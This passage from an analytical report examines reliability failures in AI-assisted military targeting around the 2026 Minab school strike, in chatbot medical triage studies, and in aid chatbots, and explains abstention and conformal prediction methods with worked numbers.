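The newspaper had also reported that targeting staff used images that nobody had updated for seven years, which would date them to about 2019. The wall had been up for at least three years by then, and images from 2018 showed the coloured walls and pitch. Old images therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Either reviewers did not look closely, or the military label led them to see a school as part of a base.

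Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders ignored the warnings about old intelligence for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The warnings were in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The reports do not establish whether anyone saw a warning about this building.

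Just Security reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were at the school when three missiles hit the compound. Bloomberg instead reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and the ground beside it.

The death tolls differ too. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded in an assessment updated in October, and a United Nations mission also reported 157 deaths. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156, including 120 children. Bloomberg reported in September that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 13 July, from some two dozen Democrats, cites reports of at least 175 dead. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, made up of 168 children and 14 adults, but Livingstone's March article gives at least 168 as the total for everyone killed,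 so the state media count of children may be a total reported by mistake. A figure near 157 is the best supported because Airwars and the UN mission agree on it.

### Software, intelligence or staffing

No published US account suggests that anyone meant to hit a school, so the strike counts as an unintended failure. An unintended strike can still be unlawful, and the UN mission found grounds to believe this one was a war crime. Accounts of its cause differ on which of several failures mattered most.

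In Bloomberg's September investigation, officials familiar with an unpublished Pentagon inquiry described flawed intelligence, old satellite images and too much trust in Maven. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected the system to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike.

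Palantir may well be right about its responsibilities, but its reply does not explain why users expected a check that the company says was not its job. A targeting program should come with a clear statement of which checks it performs. If Maven came with one, somebody failed to pass it on to the users.

In March, other officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and that they suspected ordinary human error. Semafor's sources agreed. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two earlier US strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians after a misidentification. These earlier strikes show that the US military can make this kind of mistake without Maven.

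Human error explains well why the database was wrong, and trust in Maven would explain why staff did not catch the error later, so both accounts can be true. It is much harder to know whether the strike would have happened without the software. The false label would still have reached Central Command, but planners working more slowly might have attacked fewer sites that day or looked longer at each. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but sped up its use in decisions and left fewer chances to verify it.

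Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had cut its teams for limiting civilian harm by about 90%. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody from it checked the Minab site before the strike. The cuts removed a plausible chance of catching the error, though nobody can show that a full team would have caught it. Ten people sharing 1,000 targets would have had 100 each, but they could have started with buildings close to civilians, and Semafor notes that a fair amount of public information showed a school at the site.

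### What rests on unnamed officials

Several groups independently confirmed from satellite images that the school was separate from the base. Evidence of US responsibility is also strong. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. President Trump at one point blamed Iran. He later called it "possible" that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was responsible, but doubted that there could be a conclusive report.

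Nearly everything reported about the chain of errors comes from anonymous sources. Bloomberg, The New York Times and CNN all report that the intelligence was outdated, so that part is fairly solid, although the same officials may have spoken to more than one of them. The 2019 warning is less clear, because The New York Times had reported that the analyst told one person about the school, while Manson reported a written note in a digital system. Tim Kaine objected in a separate U.S. Senate letter that the military had kept revalidating the school as a target, but the letter relies on public reporting for the 2019 warning and so does not independently confirm it.

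The claim that staff over-relied on Maven has the weakest support, because it depends mainly on Bloomberg's unnamed sources and concerns what people expected, which satellite images can't show. Officials also have reasons to shift blame, since those who maintained the intelligence might prefer to blame the software, and those who promoted the software might prefer to blame the intelligence. Training materials, system logs and interview transcripts could help settle the matter, but none are public.

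A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that missiles had hit the school site. A general from outside Central Command submitted the inquiry's findings in April. According to Cohen's sources, by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a noteworthy strike. One US official said that the inquiry was meant to replace that review, and that the findings needed further examination because the failures went back years. O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had published nothing by 26 November.

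### A check that everyone leaves to someone else

Software can process an outdated record without malfunctioning. If the database lists a building as a naval facility, the software can map it correctly, rank it as a naval facility and suggest a suitable weapon. Each step adds detail that looks like confirmation, although nobody has looked at the building again. When the target reaches a commander, it may look just like one that an analyst verified the day before.

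Combining many sources can make this worse when several of them copied the same original entry. Five matching entries are strong evidence if five analysts made them separately, but if four are copies of the fifth, they are no stronger evidence than one entry.

The check can also be missed without anyone being unusually careless, because each person in the chain has a reason to think that someone else has done it. An analyst who has noted a change may expect the database staff to act on it. Planners may assume that the intelligence agency keeps its records current, or that Maven will flag outdated ones. A commander may assume that the planners verified the target before forwarding it. Palantir disclaims responsibility for the data.

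If 20 of 1,000 target records are wrong and a careful reviewer misses 10% of wrong records, one reviewer would miss two on average. Adding reviewers could reduce that number greatly or not at all, depending on the conditions.

| Arrangement | Share of wrong records missed | Expected number missed out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 10% | 2 |
| Three careful reviewers using independent evidence | 0.1% | 0.02 |
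| Three careful reviewers misled by the same old photographs | 10% | 2 |
| Three reviewers who each skip half the records | 17% | 3.3 |

In the last row, each reviewer relies on the other two and checks a random half of the records. Each then misses 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% of the wrong records, and all three miss 0.55³, or about 17%. Three reviewers who rely on one another can therefore do worse than one who knows that nobody else will check.

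The numbers are invented, but they suggest why repeated reviews of the Minab site may have added little safety. Another review helps if it uses new evidence, such as a current satellite image or a public map, and if a named person is responsible for it.

### Approving a thousand targets in a day

Briefly's *The Pentagon Is Using Palantir AI to Bomb Thousands of Targets* quotes Cooper as saying in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab. He was giving an opinion, but it fits everything officials have disclosed about how the military uses Maven. It is less clear what that decision could have accomplished.

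US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Working without a break, one person approving 1,000 targets would have 86 seconds per target, and ten people splitting them would have about 14 minutes per target. The military has not disclosed how many people approved targets or how long they took, but Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the time for review is "exceedingly small".

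More time alone would not have been enough. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones. An approver who sees only the database entry is probably as likely to approve the target after an hour as after a minute. Approval makes someone answerable for the strike and can stop one that is plainly wrong on the information shown, but it cannot correct a false record unless the approver has another source of information and is free to refuse.

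The rush on the first day is also a weak excuse for errors about fixed buildings. Officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, although they reportedly added hundreds more in the weeks before the war. If comparing a target with a recent image and a public map takes 15 minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or one working week for six or seven analysts. A full update takes far longer. US agencies spent more than a year updating their intelligence on several thousand North Korean targets, starting in 2017. The quick check could have identified the sites that most needed a full update, and it should detect something like a school with a football pitch.

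The military has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it remains unclear whether Central Command used the procedure for the Minab strike. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence.

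No public figures show how many proposed targets commanders reject, or why. A low rejection rate would not show whether approval filters out errors, because it could mean either that the proposals were good or that commanders approved them automatically. To find out, reviewers would need to add known errors to a test list and count how many they caught. The experiments on automation bias suggest that commanders would miss some.

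### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US military had already learned that a human decision can add little when the machine supplies nearly all the information. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing its crew of two, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. The Patriot system had classified both aircraft as incoming missiles.

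The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. They also lacked the equipment to communicate with the wider air-defence network, so they could not easily compare the classification with what others were seeing. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust its software.

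The Patriot crew believed that a missile was heading towards them, so they could have died if they had waited. In Minab, by contrast, the building was stationary, and the United States and Israel chose the day the war began.

### Changes since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Some staff had reportedly assumed that it already performed a similar check. Central Command also uses more public information and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets.

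Maven still cannot correct the main database. If it flags a school but nobody changes the record, anyone who uses the database without Maven will see the false label.

Commanders can also ignore flags for the same reason Copenhagen's dispatchers often ignored theirs. Most old records are probably still correct, so a hurried commander will be tempted to dismiss warnings based only on a record's age, as commanders reportedly did before Minab. A warning would be much harder to dismiss if it named the discrepancy, such as a public map showing a school. The Pentagon could also bar strikes on flagged sites until a named analyst has resolved the discrepancy.

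Whether the changes work will depend on what the military measures. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars of early military AI in Somalia, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the technology reduced civilian harm, although changes in the fighting can make comparisons over time hard to interpret. Better comparisons would require a record of which strikes used AI. When Airwars investigated a death in the February 2024 US strikes on Iraq and Syria, a military spokesperson said the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning.

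## Chatbots giving medical and crisis advice

A chatbot's error is harder to trace than the one at Minab, which investigators can link to a database entry. A chatbot composes a new answer to each question, so there may be no entry to check. People already rely on these answers for urgent decisions. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. Aid organisations are also testing chatbots that answer displaced people's questions about shelter and services.

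### Why free text is hard to test

The damage model used in Florida could give a building one of only five labels, so an evaluator could count how often each label was wrong. A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), which builds a reply piece by piece from likely continuations of the conversation, based on its training text. The number of possible replies is practically unlimited, and a single reply can combine a correct diagnosis with a wrong phone number. To calculate an error rate, an evaluator must first sort the replies into categories, and the sorting can introduce more errors.

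The same process generates true and false statements, so a false one usually reads just as fluently. Researchers often call these fluent falsehoods hallucinations.

A chatbot's stated confidence may not help identify its errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) gave each chatbot 112 written cases and asked how urgently the person needed care and how confident the chatbot was. Of 1,665 confidence ratings, 95.6% were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots rated too low. Sending every answer with less than high confidence to a clinician would have flagged about 73 answers but none of those 23 errors.

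People describe the same problem in many different ways, which can also change a chatbot's answer. Some variation between answers is random, because the software usually picks among likely words partly by chance. Developers can turn most of that randomness off. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, tried this with descriptions of symptoms in Japanese. The answers became more repeatable, but the model still rated urgent cases too low. Turning off the randomness also does not prevent two descriptions of the same illness from getting different answers.

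### An experiment with 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each up to two of ten invented medical scenarios. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

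The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
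|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group did about as well as the chatbot users at choosing a level of care, and better at naming a relevant condition. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which means it did so in at most about 48% of cases. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

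The models averaged 94.9% on identifying conditions, which overstates their reliability. Without users involved, they averaged only 56.3% on where to seek care, the decision that matters most in an emergency. Many people would therefore still have received the wrong advice even if they and the models had communicated perfectly.

### Where the information was lost

Models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers supplied the facts, but in only about 69% when participants did. The share fell by at least another 34 percentage points in the participants' final answers, so the larger loss came after the model had already suggested a relevant condition.

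Part of the second drop comes from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if any condition in it was relevant. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, while participants listed only 1.33. But participants were also poor at picking the right suggestions. The share of correct conditions was 34.0% among those the models mentioned and only slightly higher, 38.7%, in participants' final lists.

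Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. These participants had a complete written description in front of them. Real patients have to notice their own symptoms and work out which ones matter, so they might leave out more, although they also have a stronger reason to get the answer right.

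Doctors get missing information by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final one in 66 cases. Language models seem much worse at asking when they should. In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) tested 11 models on reconstructed medical conversations. Even with instructions on how to proceed, the models asked for more information in only 33.5% of the cases where that was the right next step, and they often recommended a level of care too early.

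Two of the Oxford conversations show how much an unasked question can matter. Both participants had a scenario about bleeding around the brain and described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o correctly recommended emergency care to one of them, while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency because the messages were very similar. However, only the participant who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important sign of this kind of bleeding, so the difference in the model's output may have reflected a real medical difference. The advice to lie down was still dangerous because the other symptoms can also indicate meningitis. Asking how the headache began would have supplied the missing fact.

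Ordinary tests would not have predicted these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the same medical conditions, while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The researchers also repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did, and their scores on individual scenarios had no relation to the human scores.

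The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but that would mainly help with the step the tested models already did best. The researchers say it is unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people get from it.

### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

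OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested its triage recommendations, meaning its advice on how urgently a patient needs care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Doctors wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. The researchers varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. This gave 16 variants of each of the 60 cases, or 960 responses.

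The prompt required the chatbot to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), using only the information in the message, even if it would normally ask questions. In their supplement, Ramaswamy and colleagues list the underlying model as gpt-5-mini thinking, tested on 9–11 January.

Of 64 responses to clear emergencies, 33 (51.6%) recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. Of the responses to cases that needed only monitoring at home, 64.8% recommended a doctor's visit, though none recommended going to an emergency department.

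The 64 emergency responses covered only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes in which the blood becomes acidic). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and the error rate for ketoacidosis alone was 5 in 32, or 16%. The chatbot made no errors in 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta. The evidence therefore points to a weakness with emergencies that develop gradually, and the 52% error rate is a poor estimate of how often the chatbot would miss emergencies in general.

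The explanations can make a wrong answer sound plausible. In one asthma case, the reply described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A patient without medical training would find it very hard to spot the flaw in that reasoning.

Small additions to a message also changed the advice. In borderline cases, 13.3% of recommendations changed when the message included reassurance from a friend or relative, compared with 3.3% without it. Most of these changes stayed within the range doctors considered acceptable, and just over half of all the changes were towards less urgent care.

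The response to suicidal thoughts was more worrying. When a patient mentioned thinking about taking pills, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses. It appeared in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same case, although these had no bearing on the patient's need for help.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios" because health conversations in ChatGPT do not typically unfold as they did in the test. OpenAI also argued that the Oxford study had used an older model and that the company had since addressed some of the concerns, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026).

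Ramaswamy and colleagues consider their test lenient because the chatbot received clear, complete descriptions that ordinary users would not write. The Oxford transcripts support them. But the prompt also kept the chatbot from asking follow-up questions, which might have made up for a poor description, so OpenAI's objection is also reasonable.

### How the answer format changes the error rate

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined that objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They ran the 60 cases, without the 16 variations, on six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept the medical facts the same and varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer. Two language models sorted the free-text answers into the four levels of urgency.

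| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 16.7% | 81.8% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% | 80.6% |
| Like a patient's | Letter | 20.8% | 84.4% |
| Like a patient's | Free text | 50.0% | 78.7% |

The overall scores barely changed, but the error rate for emergencies ranged from 17% to 50%. In the version closest to how people use a chatbot, with a patient's wording and a free-text answer, the emergency error rate was about as high as in the original study.

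Fraile Navarro and colleagues attribute much of this to the scoring. When chatbots gave free-text answers to questions in patients' wording, every emergency scored as too low had received the level "within 24–48 hours". But those answers typically told the patient to get seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if certain signs appeared. The four-level scale has no level for that advice. A physician on the team judged the two such answers in an audit sample safe. The same physician doubted that the case of asthma, the illness that produced most of the errors, was clearly an emergency, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care for it.

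These results show that the 52% figure depends on the format, but they are weaker evidence that the free-text advice is safe. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so the advice itself may have changed as well as its score, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge.

Patients also have to follow the advice. About 60% of all free-text answers made urgent care depend on something the model did not know, such as a blood sugar reading. In the Oxford experiment, many participants left even a simple correct suggestion out of their final answer. So some patients would probably remember "see a doctor today" and forget the condition that should send them to hospital.

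Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for a test in which the model can ask questions and receive answers written in advance. That would show whether follow-up questions improve the advice. A separate experiment with human participants would be needed to find out whether people act on the advice.

### Results from newer models

The newest models in a published test of this kind did better, but still made errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Each chatbot gave 50 responses to high-risk cases. ChatGPT-5.5 rated the case too low in 8% of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. The cases differ from those in the January test, so the figures do not measure how much the models have improved.

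OpenAI reports that in a comparison of 3,500 responses, doctors found that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, missed fewer warning signs than older models or other doctors, and less often failed to ask for needed context. The doctors who wrote replies had unlimited time. This is good evidence that the replies have improved, but it comes from the company that sells the product and does not measure what users do after reading them.

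OpenAI opened the health service to users across the United States in July (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Oxford experiment or the ChatGPT Health test on models released since then, such as GPT-6 and Claude Fable.

### Signpost's agents for displaced people

The International Rescue Committee (IRC), a refugee aid organisation, runs an information service called Signpost, which has reached more than 20 million people in about 30 countries since 2015. Staff called moderators answer questions on websites and social media. The IRC has piloted AI agents for this work in eight countries. It mostly describes the agents as helping staff, but in some places they also deal with users directly.

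In early pilots, the software's replies met Signpost's quality standards about 75% of the time, and staff productivity rose by nearly 70%. The IRC concluded that staff had to review every reply before sending it. Of 1,000 drafts, about 250 would need correction or replacement, and if staff caught 90% of those, 25 poor replies would still go out. If productivity means replies handled per hour, staff would also have about 41% less time for each one, which could make poor replies harder to catch.

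The IRC now designs each agent for a particular job, with set safety rules and "knowledge boundaries". A common way to enforce such a boundary is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of approved documents for passages relevant to the question, adds them to the model's input and instructs the model to answer only from them.

The quality of the collection matters. Command R+, one of the models in the Oxford experiment, searched the open internet before replying, and its users did no better than the others. An approved collection at least excludes unreliable websites, but a model can still misread a passage or add something that is not in it.

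Signpost's quality framework scores replies on four qualities:

- Trauma-informed: the reply uses supportive language that suits the person's concern.
- Client-centred: it is clear, specific to the person and deals with their most urgent need.
- Safe: it protects confidentiality, avoids opinions and stereotypes, and refers the person to an expert when the case meets set criteria.
- Managing expectations: it is open about what the chatbot cannot do, with wording such as "we don't offer legal advice".

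Signpost added the last quality because of a failure it has publicly reported. Staff responsible for protecting clients noticed that the chatbots were giving commands in an authoritative tone. This can be dangerous for someone deciding whether to cross a border or report an assault, because the chatbot lacks full information about the risks that person faces.

The framework's four scores do not include accuracy, which is a serious gap. Signpost considered accuracy and relevance but judged that the four qualities it chose covered some of the other factors. A warm, clear and modest reply could score well on all four and still direct a family to a closed shelter. Scorers can detect that error only by checking the facts separately.

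The IRC says it publishes its failures along with its tools, which is more than most organisations in this field do. However, the problem with commands and the 75% figure give little indication of how often the agents gave false information or whether anybody acted on it. Signpost planned to finish a risk assessment by May 2025 to help decide whether AI should answer clients directly. Publishing the results would help other aid organisations make the same decision.

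### A shelter that stopped taking families

The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (2024) describes an example of a question for Signpost that the IRC gave the Associated Press that year. A woman from El Salvador is travelling through Mexico with her son and needs shelter and services for him. Suppose that the right answer was a shelter near the bus station until this Monday, when that shelter stopped taking families and another one across town began to accept them.

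A model that answers only from its training data will probably name the old shelter, because its training ended months ago. The reply may include that shelter's correct address and a kind sentence about the journey, but nothing in it will show that the information is out of date.

Retrieval helps if someone has updated the approved documents. If staff changed the listing on Monday and the search software uses the new version, the model can name the right shelter. But the software may still be searching Sunday's copy. Or staff may have added a page about the new shelter without removing the old one, and a search that ranks pages by how well they match the question could put the old page first. An answer that matches the documents can still be wrong if the documents are out of date. Maven's users had a similar problem with the school in Minab.

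A refusal rule could stop the outdated answer. Statistical methods can set such rules more formally, but a date check is enough here. The software would not name a shelter unless staff had confirmed the listing within the past seven days. Checking only whether the search found a relevant page would not work, because the old page is relevant. The date must record when somebody last confirmed that the shelter takes families. If it changes whenever staff correct a spelling mistake, the old listing could pass the check.

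The rule has a drawback, and its size depends on how often staff check the listings. Suppose that 2% of listings change each week, staff check each listing every four weeks, and people ask 1,000 questions spread evenly across the listings. On average, listings were last checked two weeks ago, so about 4% are out of date.

| Arrangement | Questions the software answers | Questions it declines | Outdated answers |
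|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every four weeks, no refusal rule | 1,000 | 0 | 40 |
| Checks every four weeks, seven-day rule | 250 | 750 | 2 or 3 |
| Weekly checks, no refusal rule | 1,000 | 0 | 10 |

The refusal rule prevents nearly all the outdated answers but leaves 750 questions for staff. Weekly checks prevent three-quarters of the outdated answers and leave no questions for staff, so an organisation with few moderators might do better to have them check the listings. The real number of outdated answers would probably be higher in every row, because people ask about shelters most often just after one has turned them away.

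A chatbot's refusal does little for a mother who needs a bed tonight unless it connects her with a person. A moderator can phone the shelter, learn that it no longer takes families and find the new one. The moderator can also ask how old her son is, since the new shelter may not admit teenage boys. The chatbot could ask too, but the *CARE-Bench* results suggest that it often would not.

The handover fails if the message arrives at night and nobody reads it until morning, or if the moderator copies the answer from the same outdated listing. Even if the moderator answers this family correctly, the next person who asks may be sent to the old shelter unless the moderator also corrects the listing.

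## Systems that abstain when unsure, and the limits of their guarantees

The seven-day rule for shelter listings works because staff know in advance that old listings are unreliable. Other systems rarely have such a simple sign. A damage model receives only a photograph, so a rule for declining doubtful cases usually has to rely on numbers the model produces. A system that answers some cases and passes the rest to a person is called a selective predictor. Such systems appeal to emergency services because they could give reliable answers even with an imperfect model. This works only if the system declines the cases it would get wrong and somebody has time to handle the declined cases.

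### Why confidence is a poor guide to unfamiliar inputs

A typical classifier computes a number for each label in its training data and converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for "none of these". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network trained only to distinguish cats from dogs. The network must label a picture of an airplane as one or the other, and its confidence may be high if the airplane has a feature that distinguishes the two animals.

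*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* argues that a model with well-calibrated confidence could decline a question outside its training data instead of answering wrongly. But developers measure calibration on familiar cases. A network trained on cats and dogs can be right about 90% of the cat and dog photos it labels with 90% confidence, and still label an airplane as a cat or dog with the same confidence.

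Confidence measures how clearly an input favours one known label over the others. An ordinary photograph that shows two objects may get low confidence because either label would be right. Li and colleagues found that such photographs were hard to separate from unfamiliar ones. They also found that the networks were as confident on striped textures, which were unfamiliar, as on familiar images.

The researchers tested 14 image models, setting the confidence threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed. A language model that judged the relation between two sentences with 96.3% accuracy did even worse, passing more than 90% of examples from two other collections. Some of that may be harmless, because one of the collections poses the same kind of question and the model may answer many of its examples correctly.

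### How detectors of unfamiliar inputs work

Another kind of detector measures how far a picture is from the training data. A neural network converts a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer uses them to choose a label. The detector's developers record the average features for each label in the training data. The detector then calculates the distance from a new picture's features to the nearest average, allowing for how much each feature normally varies, and flags the picture if the distance exceeds a threshold.

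This kind of detection fails when the network has not learned features that distinguish the new picture from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to distinguish cats from dogs, and then showed it dogs. Given one picture of a dog and one from a familiar class, the detector rated the dog as less familiar only 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

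Developers can train a network to give low confidence on a collection of odd images. In the researchers' tests, this improved detection of most kinds of new object but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered conditions. That makes it a poor choice for a system that has to work in smoke or bad light. The researchers also added an "anything else" label to a network that recognised keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples. The network then did well on bottles and cans but not on hamsters and mice. Larger models trained on more data did better, but they improved slowly on the hardest comparisons.

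Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is misconceived. Their evidence is strongest for new kinds of object, for which none of the network's labels can be right. A house in the mountains still has a correct damage label, and the researchers accept that many users would rather have a model that copes with changes of setting than one that flags them. Simple checks catch only the problems that somebody has anticipated, but for those they are more dependable than a learned detector. A limit on image resolution, for example, would have stopped the shrunken drone image from Dekle Beach.

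### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction uses cases with known answers to measure how far a model's confidence can be trusted, and then outputs a set of labels instead of a single one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure. Suppose a damage model has four labels, and inspectors have visited 99 buildings that the developers kept out of training. The agency will accept a 10% chance that the set leaves out the correct label.

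1. Run the model on the 99 buildings. Each building's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a high score means that the model did badly.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Find the cut-off, which is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up if necessary. Here *n* is the number of held-out examples and *α* is the error allowance. The position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.
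4. For a new building, calculate the score that each label would have if it were correct. Output every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.80, a label passes when the model gives it a probability of at least 20%.

| | No damage | Minor | Major | Destroyed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House A | 93% | 5% | 1% | 1% | No damage |
| House B | 5% | 50% | 40% | 5% | Minor or major |

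An agency could accept the answer for House A and send House B to an inspector.

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new building is like the 99 others, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the label meets the cut-off.

This reasoning holds for any model, but a bad one produces large sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were random noise, the sets would contain randomly chosen labels, enough of them to include the right one 90% of the time. The guarantee would still be valid, but an agency using such a model would get almost no useful answers.

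### The assumption behind the guarantee

The new building must be exchangeable with the held-out ones, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls this condition. This means that all orderings of the 100 buildings are equally likely, so any of them could equally well have been the new one. Ninety-nine houses on a flat coast and a hundredth in a mountain valley do not meet this condition. If the model does worse in the valley, the correct label will miss the cut-off more than 10% of the time. Users cannot tell this from the output, because a set containing only a wrong label looks the same as a set containing only the right one.

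Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all buildings and can hide poor results for a minority. If one building in ten is heavily damaged, the sets could include the correct label for 95% of the others and only 45% of the heavily damaged ones. As a remedy, Angelopoulos and Bates describe calculating a separate cut-off for each label, which requires enough inspected examples of the rare labels. With a 10% error allowance, the minimum is nine per label, because with eight the cut-off would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist. With a 1% allowance, the minimum is 99, and few agencies have inspection records for 99 destroyed houses that no developer has used for training.

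Using the sets to decide when to abstain weakens the guarantee further. Suppose the system processes 1,000 buildings and leaves the correct label out of 100 sets, which is the 10% error rate the agency asked for. It gives a single label for 600 buildings and abstains on the other 400, whose sets contain several labels. Sets with several labels are less likely to miss the right one, so nearly all of the 100 errors could be among the 600 single answers. The agency would then be acting on answers with an error rate of almost 17%. To control the error rate of the answers it uses, it has to test those answers separately.

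### How many trials support a claim

The simplest such test is to check a number of the system's answers and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an error rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049.

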